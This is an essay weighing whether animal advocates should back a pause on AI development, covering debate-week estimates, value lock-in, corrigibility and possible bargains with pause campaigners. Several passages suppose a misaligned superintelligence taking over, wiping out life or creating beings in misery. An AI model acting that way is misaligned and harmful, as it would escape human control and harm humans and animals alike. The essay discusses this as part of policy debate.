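A pause would prolong the terrible conditions farmed animals live in now, but the future could be worse, and for far more animals. Simon Eckerström Liedholm (2026), a researcher at the non-profit Wild Animal Initiative, points out in *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?* that the number of animals on Earth can't fall below zero, while people could seed many planets with life or create simulated animals that feel pain. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, a bad outcome could therefore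 add more suffering than a good one could remove.

Dickens may also be wrong that advocates would lose their influence. In the *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, Lee Wall, who has worked on aligning AI with animals' preferences, suggested that the outcome depends on how much AGI adds to what advocates can do. A small charity with a thousand AI campaigners might achieve more than it does now. But meat companies could afford more of them, and the charity might get none if a few people controlled AGI.

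### What the time would be for

Dickens makes a fuller case in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* (2026). Post-alignment problems are the dangers that would remain even if developers could make a superintelligence pursue the goals they chose. He lists eight, including AI-assisted coups, permanent mass unemployment, mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, and AI that takes no account of animals. Any one of them could ruin the future. If people independently had a 90% chance of solving each problem, they would have only a 43% chance of solving all eight. The chances are probably linked, which would make 43% too pessimistic, but this doesn't affect his main point that a pause gives people more time to work on all eight.

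Dickens sees a problem with building a superintelligence and letting it solve the rest, whether its values are fixed or open to change. If they were fixed, people would have to settle the moral questions beforehand, including how much animals matter. If the system were corrigible, meaning that it obeyed its controllers and let them change its goals, people could go on thinking about ethics with its help. But whoever controlled it first could use it to take over the world, and the treatment of animals would then depend on that person.

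One commenter, though sympathetic to a pause, objected that this is more a political problem than a philosophical one. The commenter argued that an AI aligned with somebody who cares about animals will care about them too, so what matters is who has influence over it when developers switch it on. Dickens accepted much of this but saw almost no chance that good people would win a struggle for that influence. If the commenter is right, advocates should spend a pause working on who controls AI, and moral philosophy matters less.

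Dickens thinks the best argument against campaigning for a pause is that one would be hard to get. He still expects getting a pause to be easier than solving every problem quickly without one, though he is not confident that campaigning for it is the best use of effort.

But a pause doesn't improve anyone's values unless people use the extra time well. Dickens (2026), in *Sentient Welfare Across Three Futures*, lists work that makes sense if superintelligence is a long way off, including moral philosophy, traditional animal advocacy and efforts to widen the range of beings people care about. The record of such efforts is mixed. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities noted at the symposium that rich societies have industrialised animal farming while reporting more concern for animals. Another participant, Jo_, said that people's moral intentions towards animals have had no relation to animals'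 total welfare, which has changed mostly because of how people use land. If that continues, ten more years of growing sympathy might not help animals.

Advocates might not have to persuade the whole public, though. Eckerström Liedholm cites a review of about 70 ethical guidelines and policy documents on AI, only two of which explicitly mentioned animal welfare. Anthropic has since added a reference to animal welfare to the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. A few people at a few companies can make changes like that within a year, so even a short pause has some value, although Anthropic made its change without one.

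Before campaigning for a pause, Holly Elmore of PauseAI earned a doctorate in evolutionary biology and spent three years at Rethink Priorities working on wild animal welfare, including how other species might experience pleasure and pain differently. She applies the same concern to AI in *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*. She says people argue about whether humans will respect conscious machines even though nobody knows whether the machines would find their own existence acceptable. Dickens believes a good number of pause campaigners have a background in animal advocacy, but Elmore is the only one he names.

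### The forum's debate week

The Effective Altruism Forum held a debate from March 23 to 29, 2026, on whether AGI that goes well for humans will also go well for animals (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*). The debate showed how little agreement there is. The final debate statement predicted this outcome without giving a probability, but an earlier version said "probably", defined as a 70% chance. Somebody who put the chance at 60% should have disagreed with the earlier version but might have agreed with the final one. Dickens, who put it at about 70%, wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle.

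Readers voted by placing themselves on a scale from disagreement to agreement. The slight majority against the statement doesn't mean that most voters expected AGI to be bad for animals. Jim Buhler voted 0% but wrote in Tremlett's discussion thread that he didn't believe the opposite either. He thinks people have no good reason to assume either answer and shouldn't base their priorities on one. According to a Claude-written summary that Tremlett posted during the symposium, several others voted at or near 0% for similar reasons. The voters were self-selected, and nobody asked them about a pause.

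The most common argument against the statement was that industrialisation made people much richer but also gave them factory farms. Erich Grunewald replied that this pattern could reverse, because substitutes have more room to improve than farming does, so treating animals kindly should become cheaper at some point. His argument is plausible, but he didn't say when this would happen.

Peter Wildeford's comment explains some of the disagreement by distinguishing two ways to read the statement. The first is that whatever makes AGI go well for humans also makes it go well for animals. Wildeford doubted this because he expects developers to align AGI mainly with the human values of about 2025. The second is that animals probably do well in worlds where humans do well, for whatever reason. He was more hopeful about this because such worlds would be rich and technologically advanced, and factory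 farming might not suit them. The first reading matters more for judging a pause meant to make AI safe for humans, because the question is whether that safety work would also help animals.

Estimates of the chance of a good outcome for animals varied widely. Aidan Kankyoku put it at 70%, which he thought too low for advocates to stop working on how AI treats animals. Tristan Katz put it at 20% and called going ahead "a terrible gamble". He hoped nobody would conclude from the vote that the gamble was worth taking.

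### Whether AI would preserve today's attitudes

Eckerström Liedholm's estimate was about 30%. He started from an even chance and lowered it because most of the considerations he found were discouraging. In his view, AGI is most likely to go well for humans if developers align it with something like the average person's present values, which allow factory farming and mostly ignore suffering in the wild. If those values became permanent, people would stop extending their concern to more kinds of animals.

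Eckerström Liedholm's 30% and Hazo's 32% measure different outcomes. Hazo's figure is the chance that AI ends factory farming. Eckerström Liedholm counts an outcome as good for animals only if the balance of their experiences is positive overall and much better than today. He includes wild animals, so ending factory farming might not be enough. His standard for humans is much lower, since they need only be at least as well off as now. Lee Wall would say that AGI had gone badly for humans if it froze today's values. Under that definition, many of the worlds that worry Eckerström Liedholm don't count as good for humans, so the chance for animals looks better even if nobody changes their forecast.

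Eckerström Liedholm gives a reason for a pause, though he doesn't propose one. He guesses that the sooner AGI arrives, the worse it will be for animals, even if it goes well for people. If it arrived within about five years, he expects it would go only slightly well for humans and leave little time to decide how it should treat animals. He spent only a few days on the post and describes himself as primarily a biologist, so his 30% estimate is a rough personal judgement.

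The best reply is that lock-in could favour animals. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering has the impression that people at Anthropic are more sympathetic to animals than the public is. If Anthropic reached AGI first and made those values permanent, animals might do better than under a corrigible AI that obeyed whoever was using it. A pause could take away Anthropic's chance to be first. An animal advocate who trusted the company might therefore oppose a pause, although that means relying on one company both to reach AGI first and to keep its staff's values. Tremlett preferred a corrigible AI in the long run, because he thinks people's current values are probably wrong and wants more time to improve them.

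Advocates also disagree about which values they would want to make permanent. Eckerström Liedholm warns against giving an AI a strong commitment to adding up the welfare of all animals, because if it counted every tiny sea creature, it might treat the death of all humans as minor damage. Current moral views could also be mistaken about insects or wild animals in ways that nobody has noticed. This uncertainty supports Dickens's case for waiting more strongly than any of the percentages do.

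### If AI killed animals too

If Dickens is right that a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out all life on Earth, anyone who thinks animals' lives are valuable has the same reason to want a pause as people who fear for humanity. But many animal advocates don't think most animals' lives are good. They generally regard life on a factory farm as worse than no life, and Eckerström Liedholm thinks it somewhat more likely than not that wild animals' experiences are bad overall, though he is very uncertain.

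Buhler's point that saving humans preserves factory farming holds to some extent even if people later abolish the farms. Preventing a takeover would then help animals overall only if it improved the lives of wild animals enough to outweigh the extra farming. Buhler thinks nobody can assume that it would improve their lives, or that the improvement would be large enough. People might spread wildlife to other planets, and attempts to help wild animals could backfire. He discusses an estimate that there is a 65% chance humans would reduce the number of wild animals and thereby their suffering. He sees no reason to prefer 65% to 37%, which would reverse the conclusion.

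Buhler prefers to leave open whether AI safety is bad for animals. The safety work his argument covers includes restraining AI development. He accepts that such work could also improve the futures in which people stay in control, but suspects that its effect on the risk of human extinction or loss of control matters more.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% risk of a takeover that would end farming, and a 50% chance that people would end it themselves if they stayed in control. Farming then has a 45% chance of continuing. A pause that only cuts the takeover risk to 9% raises this to 45.5%. If the pause also raises the chance that people end farming from 50% to 51%, the figure falls to about 44.6%. An increase of just over half a percentage point would be enough to leave the chance of farming continuing at 45%. Buhler's objection is therefore serious for a pause that only makes AI safe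 for humans, but a fairly small increase in the chance that people end farming could outweigh it.

The possible spread of wild animals to other planets complicates this further. Jo_ guessed that the chance of a rogue AI filling other planets with animals is 0.1% or much less, and that a human-friendly AI is at least ten times as likely to do it. On those figures, cutting the takeover risk by one percentage point makes this outcome more likely by about one chance in 11,000. The number of animals could be so large that Jo_ thinks even this small increase might outweigh everything else, though he doesn't treat this as a guide to action. Tremlett suggested that a rogue AI might instead be the more likely one to do it, because only an extremely capable AI could make other planets habitable, and he thinks the most capable systems may be the hardest to align.

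A takeover also might not end suffering. Dickens mentions that a vindictive superintelligence might create huge numbers of animal-like beings in pure misery. If that is even slightly likely, ending farming is not enough to make a takeover good for animals.

### If farming would end anyway

Many of these arguments assume that the treatment of farm animals will still matter after AGI. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka and West (2025) think it probably won't. They expect other ways of making food to outcompete farmed animals once AI has transformed the economy, because raising a whole animal to eat part of it is inefficient. Their review took about two days, and they call it research notes with rough takes. Dickens supports their advice that advocates thinking about the distant future should not focus on farmed animals but keep watching for decisions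 about animal welfare that might become permanent.

*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* reaches a similar conclusion. It describes the risk of factory farming in the far future as very low, because people will probably be able to grow delicious meat without sentient animals. Hazo expects many people to keep wanting meat from real animals, and replies in *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* that people already raise animals for food even though this wastes energy compared with eating soybeans.

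If Lizka and West are right, alternative proteins matter less to both sides. A transformed economy would end farming even without faster protein research, so opponents of a pause could no longer base their case on that research. A pause would still prolong farming by delaying the transformation, but only by the length of the delay. The future of wild animals and digital minds, however, might depend on how the transformation went.

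The case for a pause would also be weaker if farms were going to close within ten years of AGI whatever people thought about farm animals. Better attitudes won during a pause could then spare them at most ten years of farming, which would put the benefit near the short end of the range in the break-even calculation. Supporters would have to argue mainly from wild animals and digital minds, where they know least about what would help.

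A later pause could also reduce the loss to farm animals. In *We won't solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens describes an alternative in which companies develop human-level AI, use it to work on the world's major problems, and stop before superintelligence. During the pause, protein researchers could then have most of the help they hope to get from AI. But the plan would not reduce the risk that human-level AI is itself misaligned or misused. Governments would also have to stop development before AI began improving itself very quickly, so Dickens thinks anyone who prefers this plan should start preparing for a pause now.

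## Whether the two groups can bargain

Some animal advocates will still think that a pause is bad for animals. Pause supporters could offer them a pause on different terms instead of arguing with them. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes such exchanges, which are "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views" and which each side considers better than no trade.

In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian for the animals' sake. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Neither changes the other's mind, but she agrees to give 1% of her income to poverty charities if he gives up meat. Going without meat is a small nuisance to Paul, and he thinks the extra money for the poor is well worth it. Victoria roughly doubles the good she does for animals at a modest price.

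A trade works only if both sides prefer it to what would happen without it. If no single outcome meets that condition, Ord suggests the parties could toss a coin between two outcomes, or one could make a side payment, for instance by moving some of its donations to the other's favourite charity.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, explains why there is often something to trade. He imagines two groups racing to control the first AGI: deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. If the groups are evenly matched and the winner gets everything, each has a 50% chance of an outcome it values at 100 and a 50% chance of one it values at 0, for an expected value of 50. But the ecologists care most about big animals and variety of species, so the welfarists could agree to remove only 60% of the suffering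 animals, starting with insects that the ecologists would hardly miss. If each side values that outcome at 60, both should prefer it to the race.

A deal over a pause is attractive for the same reason. Pause supporters mainly want to stop general models from becoming more capable, while the animal advocates who oppose a pause mainly want protein research to continue. These aims conflict only partly, so a law could serve both.

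Tomasik also warns that what each side gets from a compromise roughly reflects its chance of winning outright. The animal movement can neither pass nor block a pause alone, so it should expect modest terms. It might get better terms by bargaining early, because the pause campaign is growing quickly and will need small allies less as it gains large ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the two sides value three outcomes as follows.

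| Outcome | Safety advocates | Animal advocates |
|---|---|---|
| No deal, and no pause | 0 | 0 |
| Plain pause | +10 | −4 |
| Pause with terms that help animals | +8 | +1 |

These numbers are invented, and the last column describes an advocate who accepts much of the argument against a pause. Each column has its own scale, so 8 points for one side can't be compared with 1 point for the other. The animal advocates would refuse a plain pause, but both sides prefer a pause with terms to no deal, so they have room to trade.

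However, a deal between campaigners produces only joint support for a pause, which will rarely decide whether one happens. If that support has a one in 1,000 chance of deciding the outcome, the deal is worth 0.008 points to the safety advocates and 0.001 points to the animal advocates.

To compare that with the cost of negotiating, suppose each side would give up $50 million of its ordinary work to gain one point. The deal is then worth $400,000 to the safety advocates and $50,000 to the animal advocates. If months of meetings, legal advice and arguments with their own members cost each side $100,000, the safety advocates gain a net $300,000 and the animal advocates lose $50,000. Both would gain if the safety advocates made a side payment of $150,000 to the animal groups. But if the chance of deciding the outcome is below about one in 2,250, the total gain is less than the total cost, and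 no side payment can make both sides better off.

The example also assumes that there will be no pause without a deal. Suppose instead that a plain pause has a 10% chance of passing anyway, and that the animal groups' support would raise this to 10.1%. Without a deal, the safety advocates can expect 10% of 10 points, or 1 point. With a deal, they can expect 10.1% of 8 points, or about 0.81. They should refuse, because the terms would weaken any pause that passed, and the added support would rarely decide whether one did. The animal advocates would gain half a point, mostly by improving a pause that would have passed without their support.

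At those odds, the safety advocates can justify giving up only about a tenth of a point, or 1% of what the pause is worth to them. To justify giving up two points, the animal groups would have to raise the chance of a pause from 10% to more than 12.5%, which would take far more influence than they are likely to have. Very small concessions from pause supporters are therefore much more realistic than a grand bargain.

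### Why such promises are hard to trust

Ord identifies two kinds of trust that a moral trade needs. The first is factual trust, which is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria, for example, can't watch everything Paul eats. Campaign groups can check each other's endorsements more easily, because endorsements are public. But the animal groups would have to give their support before a pause law passed, and once it passed, the pause group would have less reason to keep lobbying for protein research.

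Ord suggests regular checks, or money in escrow that a party loses by breaking the deal. For example, an AI safety donor could put research money in escrow that would go to an alternative protein institute if pause groups dropped the agreed terms. Ord also points out that most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would think it wrong to keep an unenforceable deal if breaking it did more good and didn't harm their reputation. This matters because many effective altruists are sympathetic to consequentialism. But they meet each other constantly, so their reputations matter. Tomasik draws on research into repeated games, in which players do well by cooperating first and withdrawing help only from those who don't return it.

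Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. Similarly, an animal group that already agreed with Dickens would support a plain pause without getting anything in return, but it could get better terms by sounding reluctant. Pause groups could also offer concessions they had always planned to make. PauseAI already exempts narrow AI, so an animal group that offered its endorsement in return for that exemption would gain nothing new. Ord thinks contracts can't solve this problem. He expects trades to work best over short periods, between people who know each other's characters and can believe each other about what they would otherwise have done.

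Money raises a similar difficulty, and the blogger Jeff Kaufman discusses it in *Counterfactual Trust*. A gift to a charity that many people support may free other donors to spend their money elsewhere, possibly on things the giver dislikes. If AI safety donors paid for open research on growth media, an animal funder who had planned to pay for it could spend the money on something else, including faster development of general AI.

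Some people may also find such a bargain offensive. Tomasik notes that offering people money to compromise on a sacred value tends to make them less willing to do so, although they will sometimes trade one sacred value for another. An activist who regards factory farming as an atrocity may hear "accept another six months of it and we'll fund a laboratory" as a bribe. An offer to help win lasting protection for animals would probably be more acceptable, even if both offers had the same monetary value.

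### Terms the two sides could discuss

Safety campaigners can't grant any useful term of a bargain themselves. Legislators, regulators and AI companies would have to do that, so in practice the two groups would be promising each other to ask those bodies for the agreed terms.

An exemption for food-protein models is the obvious place to start. Few such models come near any proposed limit on training, so under most proposals the exemption would require little compromise from pause supporters but also do little for animals. It would help animals most under MIRI's draft treaty, whose caps apply to every kind of AI. Animal groups should also check the wording, since a broad exemption for narrow AI would protect the programs that help farmers crowd more chickens into a barn. An exemption limited to alternative proteins and medicine would avoid that.

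Public money for open research could be worth more. Researchers badly need shared data on growth media for farm animals' cells, which companies have little reason to publish. A programme of $100 million a year would exceed the $73.9 million that cultivated meat and seafood companies raised in 2025. The programme would not weaken a pause, so pause groups would give up only lobbying time and goodwill. But legislators would have to renew the money every year, and each renewal would give those from ranching states a chance to cut it.

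It would be awkward for pause groups to request faster approval of alternative proteins. Roll Call reported that the Sanders and Casar bill would make AI companies submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The bill's supporters would be asking for slower decisions on AI and quicker ones on food. They could reasonably reply that a bad batch of chicken doesn't carry the risk of an AI takeover, but talk of a fast track may not reassure shoppers who already distrust cultivated meat. More reviewers and a deadline for the FDA's safety consultation would be easier to defend than lower standards.

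Animal advocates also want AI companies to include animals in the published rules for their models. According to *The state of the AIxAnimals field*, they hope that adding animal welfare to companies' benchmarks and constitutions could change outcomes for huge numbers of animals before those outcomes are locked in. There is a modest precedent in the EU, whose expert group on AI published a checklist in 2019 that asked developers whether they had considered risks to animals, according to *Bringing about animal-inclusive AI*. The group was only advisory.

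This term would increase the chance of a good long-term future for animals, which had a large effect on the break-even calculation, and it doesn't depend on a pause. Safety researchers can help by designing tests of how models treat animals. Its weakness is that other lobbies can make the same request. If companies got used to adjusting their models' values for organised groups, the meat industry could ask for changes too, and it has much more money.

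An end date may matter most to animal advocates who fear that a pause would become permanent. In the earlier example, a 1% chance of a permanent pause did twice as much expected harm as a one-year delay. The Sanders and Casar bill has no end date, because its pause would last until a new federal department had set safety rules.

Pause supporters would object that companies could wait for a fixed date to pass, even if no one had made AI safer. A law could instead expire after, say, three years unless legislators voted to renew it. Indiana and Texas wrote expiry dates into their bans on cultivated meat, so even politicians who dislike the product are familiar with such provisions. Of these terms, this would still be the biggest concession for safety advocates, because they could lose the pause in a single vote.

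### The exemption and biological weapons

Biosecurity advocates, who try to prevent engineered pandemics and biological attacks, want tighter controls on some biological design tools. Many of them belong to the same circles as AI safety advocates. A broad exemption for food-protein models could lead them to oppose the deal, and safety groups would probably side with them.

A model that can redesign a growth factor might also help design a toxin. If the law exempted any model whose developer said it was for food, any developer could avoid scrutiny by claiming that purpose.

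The Sanders and Casar bill would ban systems that could help to design biological weapons. A food exemption that overrode this ban would remove a safeguard that many of the bill's supporters care about, but if the exemption left the ban in place, a food company might not know whether its model was legal.

Regulating AI tools according to what they can do would remove much of the conflict. Programs that choose the next growth medium to test, adjust the feed for a yeast, or write burger recipes do not design proteins. Legislators could exempt these tools outright, and they account for most of the measured gains in alternative protein research so far. General protein-design models could go through the same security checks whether they are used for food or medicine, with access for approved laboratories.

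Food researchers would lose little under that arrangement. They don't need data on dangerous viruses or toxins, and they could license a model that had already passed the checks for medical use. Small companies might struggle with the paperwork, so animal groups could ask for a quick, cheap way to get an approved model. They would be asking for much less than an exemption from biosecurity rules, and biosecurity advocates might even support the request, since it would give laboratories a reason to use supervised tools.

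### Gifts from AI company staff

*The Bay Area's animal welfare movement wants to recruit AI*, a March 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, covered a February meeting of animal advocates and AI researchers in San Francisco. It reported that animal charities expect large gifts from AI company employees. Much of those employees' wealth is in company shares, which a pause could make less valuable. Charities hoping for these gifts therefore have a financial reason to keep quiet about a pause or oppose one.

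The size of that reason depends on whether the charity would lose money through the pause itself or by offending a donor. Suppose a charity expects $5 million from AI staff, and a pause would cut this by a fifth, or $1 million. If the charity's position has only a one in 1,000 chance of deciding whether a pause happens, opposing it protects just $1,000 on average. Offending a donor is the greater danger. If speaking up for a pause created a 5% chance of losing the whole gift, the expected loss would be $250,000, whether or not a pause happened.

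Expected donations suggest a possible motive, but there is no sign that an animal charity has changed its position to please AI staff. No animal organisation appears to campaign against a pause. Silence about a pause proves little, because most animal charities had no position on frontier AI before they expected the donations.

The donors may not want charities to oppose a pause. Some of the people most likely to give to animal charities may have signed the July petition in which AI company employees asked for a slowdown. AI safety charities seek money from the same employees, and many still criticise the companies. An animal charity could reduce suspicion by publishing what share of its income comes from AI staff and deciding its position on a pause before the largest gifts arrive.

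Pause groups need a large and varied coalition, because a law that slows a rich industry will need support from people who agree on little else. A few animal charities would add less to that coalition than churches, unions or a popular conservative broadcaster would.

### Would pause campaigners lose conservative allies?

Campaigners have worked hard to attract the political right. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes how about 90 people came to a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing who else would be there. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, and the meeting produced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. In September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both called for stronger oversight of AI at a conference in Washington (Stan, *Hit the brakes*,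 2026). Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "the only issue" on which Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

Cultivated meat could easily divide such a group. When Florida banned it in 2024, for example, Governor Ron DeSantis said the state was fighting "the global elite's plan" to make people eat insects and meat grown in a petri dish (Office of Governor Ron DeSantis, *Governor DeSantis Signs Legislation to Keep Lab-Grown Meat Out of Florida*).

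He has also become one of the best-known Republican critics of AI. In December 2025 he proposed an AI "bill of rights", along with limits on sexual chatbots and data centres (WLRN, *'Age of darkness and deceit'*, 2025). The state's House of Representatives blocked the main bill. In May 2026 he signed a law meant to make large data centres pay the full cost of their electricity. The law also strengthened local governments' power to refuse them (Turner, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, 2026). In October he criticised OpenAI's chief executive for saying the world should accept "some bad things happening" in exchange for AI's benefits (Turner, *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman*, 2026).

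DeSantis's AI measures deal with children, consumers and electricity bills. He doesn't appear to have called for a halt to training frontier models, so pause campaigners have no support from him to lose. He will also leave office soon, because Florida's term limits barred him from running again in 2026. He matters more as an example of the kind of politician they might hope to win over, who distrusts AI companies and cultivated meat companies for similar reasons. He can say of both that rich outsiders are forcing a technology on ordinary people.

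Opponents of a pause could use that language against a joint campaign. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported. If a treaty limited American AI and promoted cultivated meat, his allies could attack both parts as globalist.

Geography also makes a bargain harder. The Future of Life Institute has begun an advertising campaign on AI, costing up to $8 million, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to its *Statement of shared principles on AI* (2026). Iowa raises more pigs than any other state, and North Carolina is another leading producer. In the institute's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. That view is far more popular than cultivated meat, though it isn't the same as support for a pause. Campaigners would be taking a risk by promoting human control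 of AI and cultivated meat together. The nine states that have passed bans on cultivated meat elect 18 of the 100 US senators.

Safety advocates have a further reason to be suspicious. In the worked example, suppose the terms drove away enough conservatives to cut the chance of a pause from 10% to 9%. The safety advocates' expected value would fall from 1 point to 0.72, while the animal advocates' would still rise from −0.4 to +0.09. Defeating the pause altogether would also leave animal advocates better off than a plain pause would. A legislator who wanted to defeat a pause bill could therefore add money for cultivated meat to it and claim to be helping animals.

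Less conspicuous terms would cause fewer problems. DeSantis has said he is excited about AI in medical research, and Casar hopes for medical breakthroughs. A narrow exemption for biological research could appeal to both and also cover food. The bill could include an expiry date without mentioning meat. Public money for alternative proteins is the term most likely to provoke opposition, so animal groups could pursue it in a separate bill. Opposition to the funding would then not be a reason to vote against a pause.

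### Who could make a deal

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for animal groups to support a pause in return for help with alternative proteins, and there is no sign that anyone has tried such a bargain. People in both movements have suggested a related exchange. Animal campaigners, who have pressured some of the world's largest companies into changing how they treat animals, could use the same methods to win safety commitments from AI companies. In return, technical safety researchers would give animals proper consideration in their work on aligning AI. This exchange would not require a pause, and each side would contribute something it is unusually good at.

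Nobody can make an agreement on behalf of either movement. PauseAI could put a food exemption in its own demands, but it couldn't commit ControlAI, MIRI or a senator. The Pro-Human AI Coalition coordinates AI policy work among more than 50 organisations, but it covers only part of the field and does not list slowing development among its lines of work. Animal advocates are at least as divided. Faunalytics' *AI In Animal Advocacy* describes opinions ranging from enthusiasts who have gone "all in" on AI to people who refuse to use it on principle. The enthusiasts might reject a pause on any terms, while people who refuse to use AI might support one without being asked.

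A large funder of both causes could do more to secure an agreement than any single campaign group. It could pay for the protein research and the negotiations, and make some grants conditional on keeping the agreement. But the grants would only secure the cooperation of the charities that received them, and those charities' supporters could still write to their representatives to oppose what had been agreed.

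Legislatures are a better place for a binding trade. Ord's most familiar real examples are exchanges of votes, in which an independent senator or a small party holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for one policy it cares about. The parties can see each other vote, and they need to trust each other only until both votes are over. If a pause bill were one vote short, a legislator who cared about animals could demand an exemption or an expiry date and be fairly sure of getting it. In the worked example, that legislator's support would be certain to decide the outcome, rather than having a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so.

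Organised trades among the public have had mixed results. During the 2000 and 2004 US elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes between states, and a federal appeals court later ruled that this was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to opposing political parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any matches, presumably because of unresolved questions about election law. Tomasik suggests other reasons why opposing donors rarely make such deals. Each side may overrate its own effectiveness, and donors may care more about showing loyalty than changing policy.

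### Cooperation without a contract

The two groups can do much of this without a bargain. Ord distinguishes moral trade from an ordinary alliance, such as a utilitarian and a Hindu promoting vegetarianism together for different reasons. An alliance needs less trust than a trade because each partner already wants to do its part, and it doesn't matter whether the other would have done so anyway.

Pause groups could start by stating that their proposals would not restrict growth-medium programs or most protein models. Elmore has declined to commit PauseAI to exemptions beyond its current ones, but even a published list of examples would help protein researchers and animal advocates judge what they could lose. Animal groups that favour a slowdown could publicly endorse one, and those that don't could still ask for better wording before deciding to oppose it.

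Small concessions can make sense even when large ones don't. In the earlier case, a plain pause has a 10% chance of passing and animal groups could raise it to 10.1%. Suppose a clearer exemption loses safety advocates 0.05 points and makes a pause one point less bad for animals, at −3 instead of −4. The safety advocates' expected value rises from 1 to 1.005, and the animal advocates' rises from −0.4 to about −0.3. The animal advocates would still prefer no pause, but both sides are better off than if they had ignored each other. Agreeing on a paragraph of text should also take days rather than months.

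The two groups could also work together on the rules for AI models, since safety researchers know how to test whether a model follows its rules and animal advocates know which situations to test. A shared set of tests might cover advice to a farmer about stocking density, or a purchasing agent's choice of eggs. Researchers could publish the results whether or not a pause law passed, and conservative allies would have little reason to object to another organisation's benchmark.

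Cooperation of this kind won't persuade an advocate who is certain that only superintelligence can end factory farming, and it won't produce $100 million a year for research. It also relies on goodwill. Either side could lose that through a careless campaign, for example if animal groups described pause supporters as defenders of factory farming, or if pause groups tried to please ranchers by calling cultivated meat a Silicon Valley fantasy.
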